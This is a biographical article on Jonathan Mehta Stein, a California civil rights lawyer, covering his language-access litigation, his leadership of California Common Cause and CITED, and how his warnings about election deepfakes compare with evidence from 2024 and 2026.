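# Jonathan Mehta Stein: from voting rights law to AI and elections in California

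## Legal training and the fight over translated ballots

Jonathan Mehta Stein is a civil rights lawyer in California whose work has moved from voting rights to the regulation of artificial intelligence in elections. He spent four years in journalism, then earned degrees in law and public policy from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. He worked on voting rights at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California and, from 2016, at the Asian Law Caucus, a San Francisco legal organisation that serves low-income Asian and Pacific Islander communities. In May 2020 he began five years as executive director of California Common Cause, the state branch of a nonpartisan group founded in 1970 that campaigns on voting, redistricting, money in politics and open government. During that time he co-founded the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which sponsors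 bills and advises legislators on AI and election disinformation (false information spread to deceive people). One of its main concerns is deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

### From journalism to the Board of Regents

Stein grew up in Cupertino, in Silicon Valley, and graduated from Harvard in 2005 with a degree in English literature. He spent the next four years at the magazine Mother Jones, where he worked as a researcher, assistant editor, blogger, and 2008 presidential campaign correspondent, according to Election SOS's short biography, *Jonathan Mehta Stein*. In the League of Women Voters of Oakland's *Meet Jonathan Mehta Stein, Executive Director, Common Cause California*, Stein says he changed careers because of what he saw after the campaign, when he covered the new Congress and watched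 an agenda with a broad popular mandate stall there. In his view, campaign contributions from insurers and drug companies gave their opposition to health care reform as much weight as the support of hundreds of millions of Americans. He also told Tamanaha, in *New director for California Common Cause to fight model minority myth*, that in many ways he does this work because of his mother's experience as an immigrant.

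While studying for both degrees at Berkeley, Stein won the student seat on the Board of Regents, which governs the whole University of California. The student regent changes every year, while 18 other regents serve twelve-year terms (Hsing, 2011, *Committee nominates 2012-13 student regent*). A committee chose Stein from 56 applicants (Daily Nexus, 2011, *New Regents To Restore Order*). The board then appointed him to serve a year as a non-voting regent-designate, followed by a year as student regent from 1 July 2012.

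Stein told the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement (2024) that when he was a regent, the state was cutting hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the university, administrators were considering very large tuition increases, and the Occupy movement was under way, so protesters took over every regents' meeting. He called the role the most difficult and taxing experience of his life. In his first year he thought he had to be as hard-charging as possible, and that any relationship with another regent would mean the power structure had co-opted him. Over time he decided it was more strategic to enter rooms that the protesters could not, and carry their message there in a different form. By January 2013, when Peng, Kulp and Wenzke (2013) interviewed him for *Stein Discusses This Week's Regents Meeting*, the university had frozen tuition, which they attributed to Proposition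 30, a tax measure that California voters had passed two months earlier. Stein was recalling his change of approach more than a decade later, but it fits what he did next, much of which involved election officials whose cooperation he needed and whom he was also prepared to sue.

### The Asian Law Caucus and the 2016 poll monitors

Stein went from Berkeley to the ACLU of California, where he spent three years as a voting rights attorney. The public record of his work there is thin. Election SOS and a Stanford Law School conference biography each mention the job in one line, and neither names a case or report from his time there.

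Stein's years at the Asian Law Caucus are much better documented. Tamanaha reports that its voting rights programme had been dormant for several years when Stein arrived to run it in 2016. Under Stein it came to specialise in language assistance: translated ballots, election materials and other help for voters who do not read English well. Low turnout was part of the reason. In the 2014 general election, 18 percent of eligible Asian Americans and 17 percent of eligible Latinos in California voted, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – California's *The State of Language Access in California's Elections* (2017) gives these figures and treats language as one cause among several. As evidence that translation helps, it cites San Diego County, where registration among Vietnamese Americans rose by 40 percent after a 2004 settlement with the federal government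 forced the county to improve language assistance. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of translation from that of other changes in those years.

Two laws govern the matter in California, and most of Stein's work at the caucus took place in the gap between them.

| | Federal law: Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act | State law: Section 14201 of the Elections Code |
|---|---|---|
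| Who decides where it applies | The Director of the Census and the Attorney General | The California Secretary of State, every four years |
| Where they count | Usually a county | A "county or precinct" |
| Threshold | More than 5 percent of voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, plus an illiteracy rate above the national one | 3 percent or more of voting-age residents |
| Which groups | American Indians, Asian Americans, Alaskan Natives and people of Spanish heritage | Any "single language minority", which the statute does not define |
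| What voters get | A translated ballot they can vote on, and all other election material in translation | A facsimile ballot: a translated copy that the voter reads while marking the English one |

State law thus covers smaller communities than federal law but gives them much less help. In November 2016 the caucus and its sister organisation in Los Angeles, working as Asian Americans Advancing Justice – California, checked whether voters were getting even that. They sent 576 volunteers to 1,286 polling places in 25 counties, with Stein's organisation responsible for the 17 counties in the north. In this kind of work, which campaigners call election protection, trained volunteers visit voting sites to find and fix barriers to voting. Earlier rounds had gone only to counties where federal law covered an Asian language. The 2016 round also included counties where only state law did, which took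 the monitors into the Central Valley for the first time.

Each volunteer had 90 minutes of training and carried a checklist of the translated documents that should be at their particular polling place. In the north, most worked in pairs, usually a lawyer with a student or local community member. If something was missing, they asked the poll workers for it. If that failed, they called in lawyers, who raised the problem with the county.

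Federal law required 1,896 translated ballots at the polling places the monitors visited, and 68 were missing when they arrived, or just under 4 percent. State law required 948 facsimile ballots, and 234 were missing, about a quarter. Yolo County was missing 3 of its 71, Contra Costa County 57 of 147, and San Diego County 10 of 19. Almost 92 percent of polling places had at least one bilingual poll worker, but where only state law called for a language, a poll worker who spoke it was present 38 percent of the time. In most cases the county had supplied the missing document, but poll workers had not put it out. Monitors found facsimiles in boxes, behind tables and under piles of paper, and some poll workers admitted they did not know what a facsimile ballot was.

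These are not statewide rates, because the organisers chose polling places partly for the size and diversity of their limited-English communities. Volunteers also filled in the checklists while dealing with problems in the room. The facsimile count excludes Los Angeles County, where federal law covered every language. The contrast between 4 and 25 percent is more reliable than either number alone, since the same volunteers gathered both on the same day. Stein's biography calls the programme the nation's largest, while the 2017 report calls it "one of if not the largest". The monitoring has continued without him. *Democracy in Action* (2026), by Asian Law Caucus and California Common Cause, reports that the two organisations sent 260 observers to more than 700 sites in 20 counties for the June 2026 primaries and again found excellent compliance with the federal requirements.

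Putting the facsimiles out would not have solved the problem. Most counties posted them on a wall, so voters had to stand there without privacy, looking back and forth between the translation and the English ballot, and people who voted by mail got no translation. In much of the Central Valley, the translation was also in the wrong language. The Secretary of State's office had told counties to provide Hindi wherever an Indian American community reached 3 percent. But in eight Valley counties, only 6,614 residents with limited English spoke Hindi at home, while 31,998 spoke a language in a census category that consists almost entirely of Punjabi in that area. Only Sutter County had started to print Punjabi facsimiles as well.

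### The California Voting for All Act

Rob Bonta, then a state Assemblymember from Oakland, introduced a bill on the subject in February 2017. Oakland North's *New bill aims to improve access for voters with limited English* (2017) traced the bill to the ballots on the wall. The two Advancing Justice organisations sponsored it, which in Sacramento means backing a bill from outside the Legislature and working for its passage. Their full report came out that May, in time to support the bill. The Los Angeles Times, in *There were serious problems in 2016 for some California voters* (2017), wrote that the data raised significant questions about the effectiveness of the existing state law. Governor Jerry Brown approved the bill, the California Legislature's *California Voting for All Act* (2017), or AB 918, on 15 October.

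Stein has said that he wrote sections of the Elections Code through this bill, and told the League of Women Voters of Oakland that it was the work he was most proud of. *AB 918* (Stein, 2017), his handout for county election officials, explains the changes. Polling places must keep at least one loose facsimile that a voter can take into the booth, and three where the language group exceeds 20 percent of the precinct. Mail voters in a covered precinct can ask for one. Poll workers must learn what facsimiles are for and provide one on request, and bilingual poll workers must wear something that shows which languages they speak. A sign near the voter roster must mention the facsimiles. After each statewide general election, counties must report how many bilingual poll workers they recruited in each language.

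Most of AB 918's measures were already in use in the better counties, and the bill made most of those practices compulsory. Yolo County had laminated loose copies, and Contra Costa County put up signs. Santa Cruz County went further by offering a Spanish ballot that people could vote on, and AB 918 lets any county do the same instead of providing a facsimile.

The law kept the 3 percent threshold for eligibility and the soft duty to make "reasonable efforts" to recruit bilingual poll workers. In a statement from Asian Americans Advancing Justice – California (2017) on the signing, Stein said that no state now did more for limited-English immigrant voters. In 2024, he told the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement that California lagged behind other states on language access. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless other states expanded language access quickly in between.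 Stein made the first as a sponsor of the bill, in the week it became law.

### *Asian Americans Advancing Justice v. Padilla*

The Election SOS biography mentions several appeal court wins from Stein's years at the caucus, including one in June 2018. A former mayor of Poway, in San Diego County, had sued to overturn the California Voting Rights Act, which minority voters use to challenge elections where a whole city votes on every seat. A federal judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing. The Ninth Circuit revived it and, in the same ruling, allowed the caucus and other groups to join the defence, according to MALDEF (2018), the Latino legal organisation that argued the appeal. The win was mixed for the groups, since the suit would otherwise have stayed dismissed.

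The larger case was about who gets a facsimile ballot, a question AB 918 had left open. On 29 December 2017, Secretary of State Alex Padilla sent counties a memorandum that settled this for the next four years. His office had ordered a special tabulation from the Census Bureau, in which 43 languages reached 3 percent in at least one precinct. Padilla treated ten of them as mandatory, those of groups the federal government had listed for California in December 2016. He added six more, including Arabic, Armenian and Punjabi, under a separate power to order facsimiles where someone gives him reason to see a need.

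The two Advancing Justice organisations and the ACLU of Northern California sued on 23 April 2018. The ACLU of Northern California's *Petition for a Writ of Mandate and Complaint* lists Stein and Winifred Kao as counsel for the caucus. According to the petition, the memorandum wrongly left out 80,141 people, nearly 6,400 because Padilla had counted by precinct and ignored the county, and the other 73,767 because he had applied the state law only to languages on the federal list.

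On the county question, the plaintiffs argued that the statute set two separate triggers by requiring the Secretary to act when a group makes up 3 percent of "a particular county or precinct". Spanish speakers who needed help passed 3 percent in 18 counties, so on this reading every polling place in those counties should have had Spanish facsimiles, even in precincts where the share was lower. Otherwise, they argued, the word "county" would have no effect. Padilla replied that the same section sends facsimiles to "affected polling places", which implies that some places are unaffected. The trial judge agreed with him and cited El Dorado County, where Spanish speakers passed 3 percent of the county as a whole but 464 of the 746 precincts had no voting-age Spanish speaker with limited English.

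The three appeal judges also agreed. In the California Court of Appeal's *Asian Americans Advancing Justice-Los Angeles v. Padilla* (2019), they found the text ambiguous and turned to its history. In 1982 legislators had dropped a statewide requirement for Spanish facsimiles so that counties could skip precincts that didn't need them. The Secretary of State at the time had warned that the word "county" might be read as the plaintiffs now read it, but the word stayed in. AB 918 had deleted a sentence that expressly allowed coverage in only certain precincts, and at oral argument the plaintiffs said the deletion restored county-wide coverage. The judges considered it an editing change, because committee reports on the bill, which two of the three plaintiffs had sponsored, had repeatedly described the precinct count as existing law. Stein's handout for county officials had also described the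 threshold by precinct, though the court did not cite it.

The dispute over languages was about the meaning of "single language minority". The plaintiffs wanted it to cover people who share any one language other than English. They said the federal definition made no sense in California because it leaves out everyone of African, Middle Eastern and Eastern European descent but includes Alaskan Natives, few of whom live in the state. Congress had chosen the four groups in that definition in 1975 based on evidence of discrimination and low voter registration. It had heard no such evidence about other language groups, and according to Senate figures, 85.7 percent of the Russian group was registered for the 1972 election.

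The California Court of Appeal held that Padilla could use the federal definition and that the plaintiffs' objection was a matter for the Legislature. The court reasoned that state legislators had used the same phrase as Congress, knowing what Congress meant by it, and had left it unchanged for decades while successive Secretaries applied the federal meaning. When legislators wanted to depart from federal law, they did so openly, as with the 3 percent threshold. The plaintiffs had argued in their complaint that legislators also knew how to borrow the federal definition when they wanted it, because a different part of the Elections Code defines language minorities by express reference to the Voting Rights Act. Both sides were inferring what legislators intended from the lack of an explicit definition, and the judges gave more weight to the long practice.

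The plaintiffs won on the threshold. Padilla had gone beyond the federal definition and used the federal coverage list, which records the groups that have passed the federal threshold in particular places. Hindi and Japanese speakers fit the definition because they count as Asian Americans, but neither group was on the December 2016 list for California, so they had no mandatory coverage however large their share of a precinct. The judges held that by starting from the list, Padilla had applied the federal 5 percent threshold to a statute that set the threshold at 3 percent.

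A hypothetical precinct has 1,000 voting-age residents, including 40 Hindi speakers and 40 Russian speakers who need help to vote in English. Each group is 4 percent of the precinct, but neither is large enough across the county for federal law to apply. Under Padilla's memorandum, neither had a right to a facsimile ballot, since neither was on the federal list. After the ruling, the Secretary must first determine whether a group falls within the four federal categories. The Hindi speakers do, as Asian Americans, and since they also exceed 3 percent, the county must provide facsimiles in Hindi. The Russian speakers do not, so they would have no right to a facsimile even at 40 percent of the precinct and would have to persuade the Secretary to use his discretion. Hindi speakers in the next precinct would have to do the same if they made up only 1 percent there, because the county-wide argument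 failed.

On 4 November 2019, the day the court ruled, the Asian Law Caucus' *Court Rules to Expand Language Access for California's Limited-English Proficient Voters* (2019) set out what the plaintiffs expected for the 2020 elections. State law would newly cover 14 Asian languages, including Bengali, Burmese, Telugu and Urdu, and would expand coverage of Hmong and Punjabi. The plaintiffs said that 56,700 residents speak these languages and that almost 1,300 precincts would have additional materials. Eleven of the 14 languages had never been covered in California. The other three are presumably Hindi, Japanese and Thai, which were on the federal list in 2013 but not by the end of 2016.

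Dividing the 56,700 by the complaint's 80,141 would not give a success rate, because the larger figure counts people whom the memorandum had left without help, while the smaller one is described only as residents who speak the languages. The plaintiffs' losses are easier to measure. The ACLU of Northern California complaint had identified 3,349 cases in which a language reached 3 percent in a precinct and Padilla declined to cover it. Russian accounted for 1,120 of those cases, and the ruling did not require him to cover any of them.

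In the Asian Law Caucus statement, Stein said he was thrilled for the Asian American voters who would get translated help for the first time, but disappointed that the judges had not agreed that the state owes the same help to every group of voters with limited English. The judges had left that complaint to the Legislature, and Stein returned there with another language access bill after he moved to California Common Cause.

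## Running California Common Cause

Stein became executive director of California Common Cause on 1 May 2020, after ten years on its board, including four as chair. He succeeded Kathay Feng, who had run the group since 2005 and was moving to a national redistricting post at Common Cause, according to California Common Cause's announcement at the time.

The executive director sets the group's campaign strategy, speaks for it in public, builds coalitions and raises money. *Executive Director, CA* (2025), Common Cause's advertisement for Stein's successor, lists a team of ten and a fundraising target of $2.1 million a year. The director reports to a senior vice president of the national organisation and promotes its agenda in California. Under Stein, separate managers ran the work on voting rights and redistricting, money in politics, government ethics, and media. The campaigns were therefore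 the work of the staff and partner groups, and Stein's own part is clearest where he spoke for them.

### Oakland's ethics commission

Stein had already spent three years enforcing the kind of rules that Common Cause campaigns for. Oakland's City Auditor appointed him to the city's Public Ethics Commission in January 2016, and he chaired it in 2018. The commission oversees campaign finance, lobbying, conflicts of interest and public access to city records and meetings. It can investigate, issue subpoenas, hold hearings and impose fines. Oakland voters gave it more authority and staff in 2014, and its budget tripled the following year.

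According to the Oakland Public Ethics Commission's *Annual Report 2018*, its staff reviewed or opened 66 allegations that year, up from 23 in 2017. They also checked contributions to every campaign in the November election, found 25 violations of the limits, and brought 22 of those cases to the commissioners before election day. The 34 cases the commission closed that year led to only one fine, of $2,550, and $5,425 in forfeited contributions, and 14 ended in a warning or advisory letter.

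The Oakland Public Ethics Commission's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2018) show Stein chairing the meeting on 5 November, the night before the election. When staff recommended closing one case without action, his motion to send it back for further investigation passed 5–1. He also seconded a motion to send a city building inspector's case to an administrative hearing, which passed unanimously. Dalju and Russell (2018), in *In the Matter of Thomas Espinosa*, had investigated whether the inspector made decisions in which he had a financial interest.

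Stein also chaired the commission's campaign finance subcommittee, whose project on barriers to taking part in campaigns drew about 500 survey responses from residents. He told Ethnic Media Services that while enforcing Oakland's campaign finance laws, he saw 93 percent of contributions come from 1 percent of the population. He was interested in Seattle's "Democracy Dollars", small publicly funded vouchers that residents can give to candidates.

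California Common Cause later campaigned for a similar programme in Oakland. In 2022 the city council voted unanimously to put the Oakland Fair Elections Act on the ballot, and the city adopted it as Measure W. But in 2025 the Oakland Public Ethics Commission reported that the vouchers had no funding for that year's elections or the 2026 elections.

### The census and the 2020 election

On his first day as director, Stein urged Californians to respond to the 2020 census. He told Ethnic Media Services that the count would guide more than $1.5 trillion a year in federal spending over the next decade. It would also decide how many seats each state got in Congress and supply the data for drawing new districts. The pandemic had stopped in-person outreach, so he wanted groups to reach people online, through messengers who knew each community's language and culture. He also wanted to raise voter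 turnout, which he put at 33 percent for Asian Americans and 36 percent for Hispanics, compared with 60 percent or more for every other group.

The pandemic also changed how people voted. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered mail ballots sent to every voter for the November election, and opponents sued. In July 2020, after the Legislature had written the order into law, voting rights groups supported the governor in an amicus letter, which lets people outside a case give the court their views. In California Common Cause's *News Clips*, Stein argues that the new law made the lawsuits moot, meaning a ruling could no longer change anything, and that the plaintiffs were continuing only to interfere with the election and confuse voters. His first argument is stronger than his second. Voters would get their ballots however the courts ruled on the order, but a plaintiff could still sincerely want a ruling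 on whether a governor may change election rules alone.

Stein supported mail voting but saw a drawback for people who needed language assistance. A poll worker could ask voters which language they wanted, but nobody would ask voters at home. Los Angeles County had sent out a mailer about language options and received nearly 70,000 requests for ballots in languages other than English. Stein urged every other county to include the same information in its remaining mailings before the ballots went out.

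California Common Cause ran an election protection programme for people who still voted in person, like the one Stein had managed at the Asian Law Caucus. He told the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement that Common Cause does this in more than 30 states and adapts the work to each. Volunteers everywhere look out for intimidation and barriers to disabled voters. In California they concentrate on translated ballots, while in other states they may spend more time on people who challenge voters' eligibility or harass poll workers.

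### Who draws the districts

Before Stein took over, California Common Cause had changed the state most through redistricting. In 2008 it led the campaign for Proposition 11, which moved the drawing of legislative districts from the Legislature to a commission of 14 citizens. The measure passed with 50.8 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Common Cause*. A second measure added congressional districts to the commission's responsibilities in 2010.

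Legislators kept one role in choosing the commissioners. A panel of three auditors narrows the applicants to 60 finalists, and legislative leaders can then strike 24 of them. A random draw picks eight commissioners from the remaining 36, and those eight choose the other six. In 2020 the leaders struck seven of the 14 Latino finalists, and the draw produced no Latino commissioners.

In Common Dreams' *Provocative Report on California Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process Raises New Questions* (2020), Feng objected that legislative leaders had struck applicants in secret, leaving no way to know why they had removed so many qualified Latinos. That month, university researchers recommended ending the Legislature's power to strike finalists. They found that the auditors had raised the Latino share of the pool at every stage, and that almost all the Democrats the leaders struck were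 Latinas.

Stein calculated that even after the strikes, there was a 90.4 percent chance of drawing at least one Latino. The chance of drawing none was therefore about one in ten, and bad luck explains much of the result. The leaders removed 40 percent of all finalists and half of the Latino ones, which lowered the Latino share of the pool from about 23 to 19 percent. That made a draw with no Latinos somewhat more likely, but it could have happened without any strikes.

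The eight then had to make up for the draw's imbalance when they chose their six colleagues. In comments collected in California Common Cause's *Press*, Stein praised them for "building a commission that looked a lot like California". He added that Latinos had been underrepresented among the applicants "from the very beginning", a problem that ending the strikes would not solve.

Audio leaked in 2022 captured Los Angeles city council members Nury Martinez, Gil Cedillo and Kevin de León and the labour leader Ron Herrera making racist and homophobic comments in a private conversation. California Common Cause condemned all four and said the recording showed what redistricting looks like behind closed doors. The state commission, by contrast, had held hundreds of public meetings to hear what residents wanted from their maps.

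### Open government and local news

Stein applied the same preference for public deliberation to the Legislature's own votes. In July 2020 the Assembly planned to let members who stayed away because of the pandemic have colleagues vote as their proxies. Stein objected because proxies could not change a vote if new facts or arguments came up in the debate. He did not oppose remote voting, as long as members took part from a known location, with safeguards against someone off camera influencing them. The Assembly went ahead with the plan.

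The group had more success on lobbying. In 2022 Newsom signed a bill it supported that required more disclosure about lobbying across the state. Stein said Californians deserved to know which "big monied special interests" were behind the laws that affect them.

California Common Cause also had a programme on the decline of local news. Stein described it in 2024 as separate from CITED's work, but he connected the two subjects. He said people used to know they could trust their local newspaper, whereas those under about 25 had grown up without one and had always got their news from social media. He suspected that this was why young people were particularly bad at telling real news from fake, but said he was speculating. If young people are worse at this, inexperience or the design of the apps could also explain it.

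### The bill that Newsom vetoed

After the Padilla ruling, California Common Cause and the Asian Law Caucus went back to the Legislature with AB 884, a bill by Assemblymember Evan Low of Cupertino. A third sponsor, the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans, joined them later. AB 884 appears to be the bill that Stein described in June 2024 as a dramatic expansion of language access, although the interview transcript calls it "AB84".

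California Common Cause's *New Bill Expands Voting Rights Through Improved Language Access* describes the bill as introduced. The state would translate registration and election materials into every language with at least 5,000 voting-age speakers in California, and each county would do the same for languages with at least 100 voting-age speakers in the county. Smaller language groups would get translated ballots they could cast, instead of facsimiles. Each county would also need a language advisory committee and a web page for translated materials, and the state would run a telephone hotline.

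The bill would have dropped the federal definition that the court had upheld. Speakers of Russian, Amharic and Somali would have gained a right to language help for the first time.

AB 884 met almost no resistance in the Legislature. The Assembly passed it 65–0 on 29 January 2024, with 15 members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB884*, and the Senate passed it on 28 August. By then the sponsors expected voters to have the new ballots by 2028, according to the Asian Law Caucus' *AB 884 to Expand Language Protections at California Ballot Boxes* (2024).

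Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September. In *AB 884 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he supported its goal but objected that it would cost tens of millions of dollars a year that the state budget did not include. Paes, an election official, told KPBS (2024), San Diego's public broadcaster, that a ballot came in 700 variations and that the county's vendor had to support all of them, with audio versions, on the machines that voters use to mark their ballots. Budget, time and the languages the vendor could handle limited what the county could offer, so it provided what state and federal law required.

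The official's account helps explain the governor's estimate, since a threshold of 100 speakers would have covered many languages with few voters in each, but it does not settle whether the help was worth the cost. In its *Statement on the Veto of AB 884* (2024), the Asian Law Caucus called the decision a significant setback, and a representative of another sponsor told KPBS that the groups would not give up. Like Oakland's vouchers, the bill was approved but not funded. Language help for Russian speakers therefore remained as it was after the court's ruling.

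### Departure and later roles

Common Cause was looking for a new California director by about October 2024. Its first advertisement, *Executive Director (CA)*, gave December as the hoped-for start. The second, in March 2025, gave May, five years after Stein began. A later Tech Policy Press biography also puts his time in the job at five years, though no public source gives his last day.

Darius Kemp succeeded Stein in 2025. The Org's *Darius Kemp* describes a 20-year career in advocacy, community building and political campaigns, including a senior post at the cannabis company Curaleaf. Kemp also studied at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy.

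Stein's next role is less clear. At a conference in Sacramento on 8 July 2025, the moderator introduced him as executive director of CITED, and Stein said he was there to represent it, according to the transcript in Capitol Weekly's *California and AI* (2025). But *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together* (Liebert and Harris, 17 October 2025) names Drew Liebert as the director. Liebert is a lawyer who spent almost two decades as chief counsel to the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

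A handover between July and October would explain those two sources, but California Common Cause's *Our People*, a list of board members from about September 2024, already gives Liebert's job as director of CITED. The two men may have held different posts with similar titles, or the moderator may have got Stein's title wrong. Stein still spoke for CITED two months after his expected departure from California Common Cause, but the sources do not establish his position or how long he kept it. The Tech Policy Press biography names no current job.

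## Why Stein turned to AI, and what Stein argues

Stein and his co-founders launched CITED on 7 November 2023, a year before the presidential election. They first called it the California Institute for Technology and Democracy. According to the launch announcement, Common Cause's *Groundbreaking New Institute Launched to Combat Dangers of AI & Disinformation* (2023), CITED would propose state laws, analyse other people's proposals, supply lawmakers and the press with impartial expertise, and educate voters.

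Stein gave two reasons for starting CITED when he spoke to the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement in June 2024. He had concluded that Congress would not act to protect elections, which left California an opportunity to lead, and he thought Sacramento was badly equipped to do so. Legislators could draw on plenty of expertise in health, education and the environment, but they asked the industry's trade associations and lobbyists for advice on technology bills. By his account, these groups usually said a bill would break the technology or stifle innovation, and very little passed. Sam Blakeslee, a former Republican leader in the Legislature who joined CITED's board, made a similar complaint at the launch.

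Stein's phrase "very little" is hard to reconcile with California's reputation. At the same launch, a director from the national Common Cause said California had a record of leading the nation in technology regulation, KQED reported. The state had also passed a law on election deepfakes in 2019. Stein considered that law inadequate, so he may have been complaining more about the quality of the rules than their number.

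CITED responded to the lobbyists by recruiting advisers and partners who had spent years at Google, Amazon and Meta. If a trade association tells a committee that the technology can't do what a bill requires, one of them can reply from experience that it can, even if that is inconvenient or bad for profits. CITED also draws on Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies deepfakes, and David Evan Harris, who worked in the technology industry before he moved to Berkeley's business school. Stein said at the Capitol Weekly conference that by July 2025 Harris was constantly travelling between San Francisco and Brussels to talk to European regulators.

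This kind of expertise can settle whether a company could build what a bill requires, but it is less useful for judging whether the result would be worth the cost. CITED also sponsors bills, so a legislator who consults it hears from an advocate, though one without a product to protect.

### The danger as Stein described it in 2024

Stein told the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement that AI tools had become so cheap and easy to use that any candidate, conspiracy theorist, foreign state or online troll could now make a convincing fake. He was less worried about fakes of politicians than about fakes that mislead voters about the election itself. His examples were a recording of an election official "caught on tape" admitting that voting machines can be hacked, a call in Governor Newsom's voice telling millions of Democrats the night before the election that their polling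 place had moved, and a copy of a county's whole election website with false information.

Stein thought the weeks after the vote would be especially dangerous. Donald Trump had gone to court in 2020 with claims of fraud and failed. If Trump lost again, Stein said, his supporters would be able to fabricate the evidence, such as a video of an official changing votes on a machine or an activist stealing ballots from a drop box.

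Stein's long-term worry was what people would do when they no longer knew what to trust. Some might find politics too unpleasant to bother with and stop voting. Others might believe whatever confirms their views and dismiss the rest as fake. He called this tribalism and thought it might be worse.

Stein did not expect anyone in authority to prevent this in time. Social media companies had cut the teams that dealt with false content, and honest candidates might feel forced to use deepfakes if their opponents did. Any bill passed in 2024 would not take effect until 2025. So he told voters to go directly to news organisations they trusted, and to check anything that seemed too good to be true before sharing it.

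### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Stein predicted that deepfakes would "inundate our political discourse" in 2024. He called the cases in other countries a dry run for what would reach the United States within five or six months.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked predictions of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections worldwide and found no apparent intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a California candidate with laryngitis typed out messages and openly played them in a cloned version of his own voice. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

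Older methods were also more common. "Cheap fakes" are misleading clips and images made by ordinary means, such as slowing down a speech so that the speaker sounds drunk. The News Literacy Project, which according to VICE catalogued about 1,000 examples of misinformation around the US presidential election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, one of the countries where Stein said deepfakes had appeared "in really dramatic ways", cheap fakes outnumbered them by more than 20 to one. In India, another of his examples, people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information.

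WIRED's database contains only cases that someone noticed and reported, so it might miss a fake sent through private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be missing many entries, though they note that a separate list covering a longer period had only 133. Even several times WIRED's 78 cases would be far from an inundation across a year of elections around the world.

Stein was right that the tools were cheap. The best-known American case was a call in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. But the case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest false stories in the last weeks of the campaign were about people eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, and AI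 was not the main reason they spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain this in a way that contradicts Stein's reasoning. They argue that the cost of making a falsehood was never the main obstacle. People who want to deceive voters also have to reach them, and most of those who believe a false story already agree with its message. If so, cheaper tools mostly give committed partisans more of what they were already consuming. The Alan Turing Institute's study of the 2024 European elections is consistent with this. It found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content, seen mostly by people who shared the views expressed, VICE reports.

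None of this research measured votes directly, so it cannot rule out a small effect in a close race. Stein's scenario for the weeks after the election also went untested in 2024, because Trump won.

### The Slovak recording

Stein's most serious example of a deepfake that might have affected a result came from Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. He said that a fake recording of the leading candidate planning to rig the vote came out in the last four days before the election, and that a pro-Putin candidate then came from behind to win.

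De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) examined this version of events in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. The recording appeared two days before the vote, when Slovak law restricts media discussion of the election. In it, Michal Šimečka, the main pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election.

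Some commentators pointed out that Šimečka had led in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that Fico's supporters were distrustful and less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote. Exit polls are also a poor way to measure the recording's effect, because they question people who have already voted, and anyone the recording had swayed would have reported their new choice.

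De Nadal and Jančárik also suggest that Fico's message was likely to do well in Slovakia without a deepfake. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and almost four in five saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. They do not conclude that the recording was harmless. Prominent politicians shared it, and it seems to have circulated widely on the messaging app Telegram, where reach is hard to measure. A fact-checker for the news agency AFP found that more than 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*.

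*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, supports Stein's view. It credits the recording with a key role in bringing disenchanted voters out for Fico, but calls its analysis speculative because of a lack of data. There is good evidence that many people heard the recording, but almost none about how they then voted. Stein had the order of events roughly right, but that order does not show that the recording changed the result.

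### From 2025 to the 2026 midterms

*AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) reports that by January 2026 some researchers considered the fears about 2024 "overblown". It also describes a case that looks more serious than Slovakia's, in which a Romanian court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after a Russian operation reportedly influenced it with AI and other digital tools. It is unclear how much of that influence came from AI.

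Spending on AI political ads was far higher in the 2026 US midterms than in 2024. On 4 September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads that campaigns and other groups had made or enhanced with AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that the project's tally had reached 220 ads by mid-October. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the final spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

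That ratio implies that the 2024 total was below about $62,000, so almost any regular use of AI would have produced an enormous increase. The total is also a poor measure of how much of each ad was AI, because it counts what groups spent to promote the ads, and an ad "enhanced" with AI need not deceive anyone. But some ads showed voters invented footage of real people. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that it carried the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported in October that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

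Stein's forecast thus fits 2026 much better than the year he made it for. He was also right about the arms race among politicians, at least on one side, since much of the new material came from established political groups. Counts of ads would miss the fake phone calls and fake county websites that worried him most. They also don't measure whether the ads changed votes, and no study of that effect has yet appeared alongside the spending figures.

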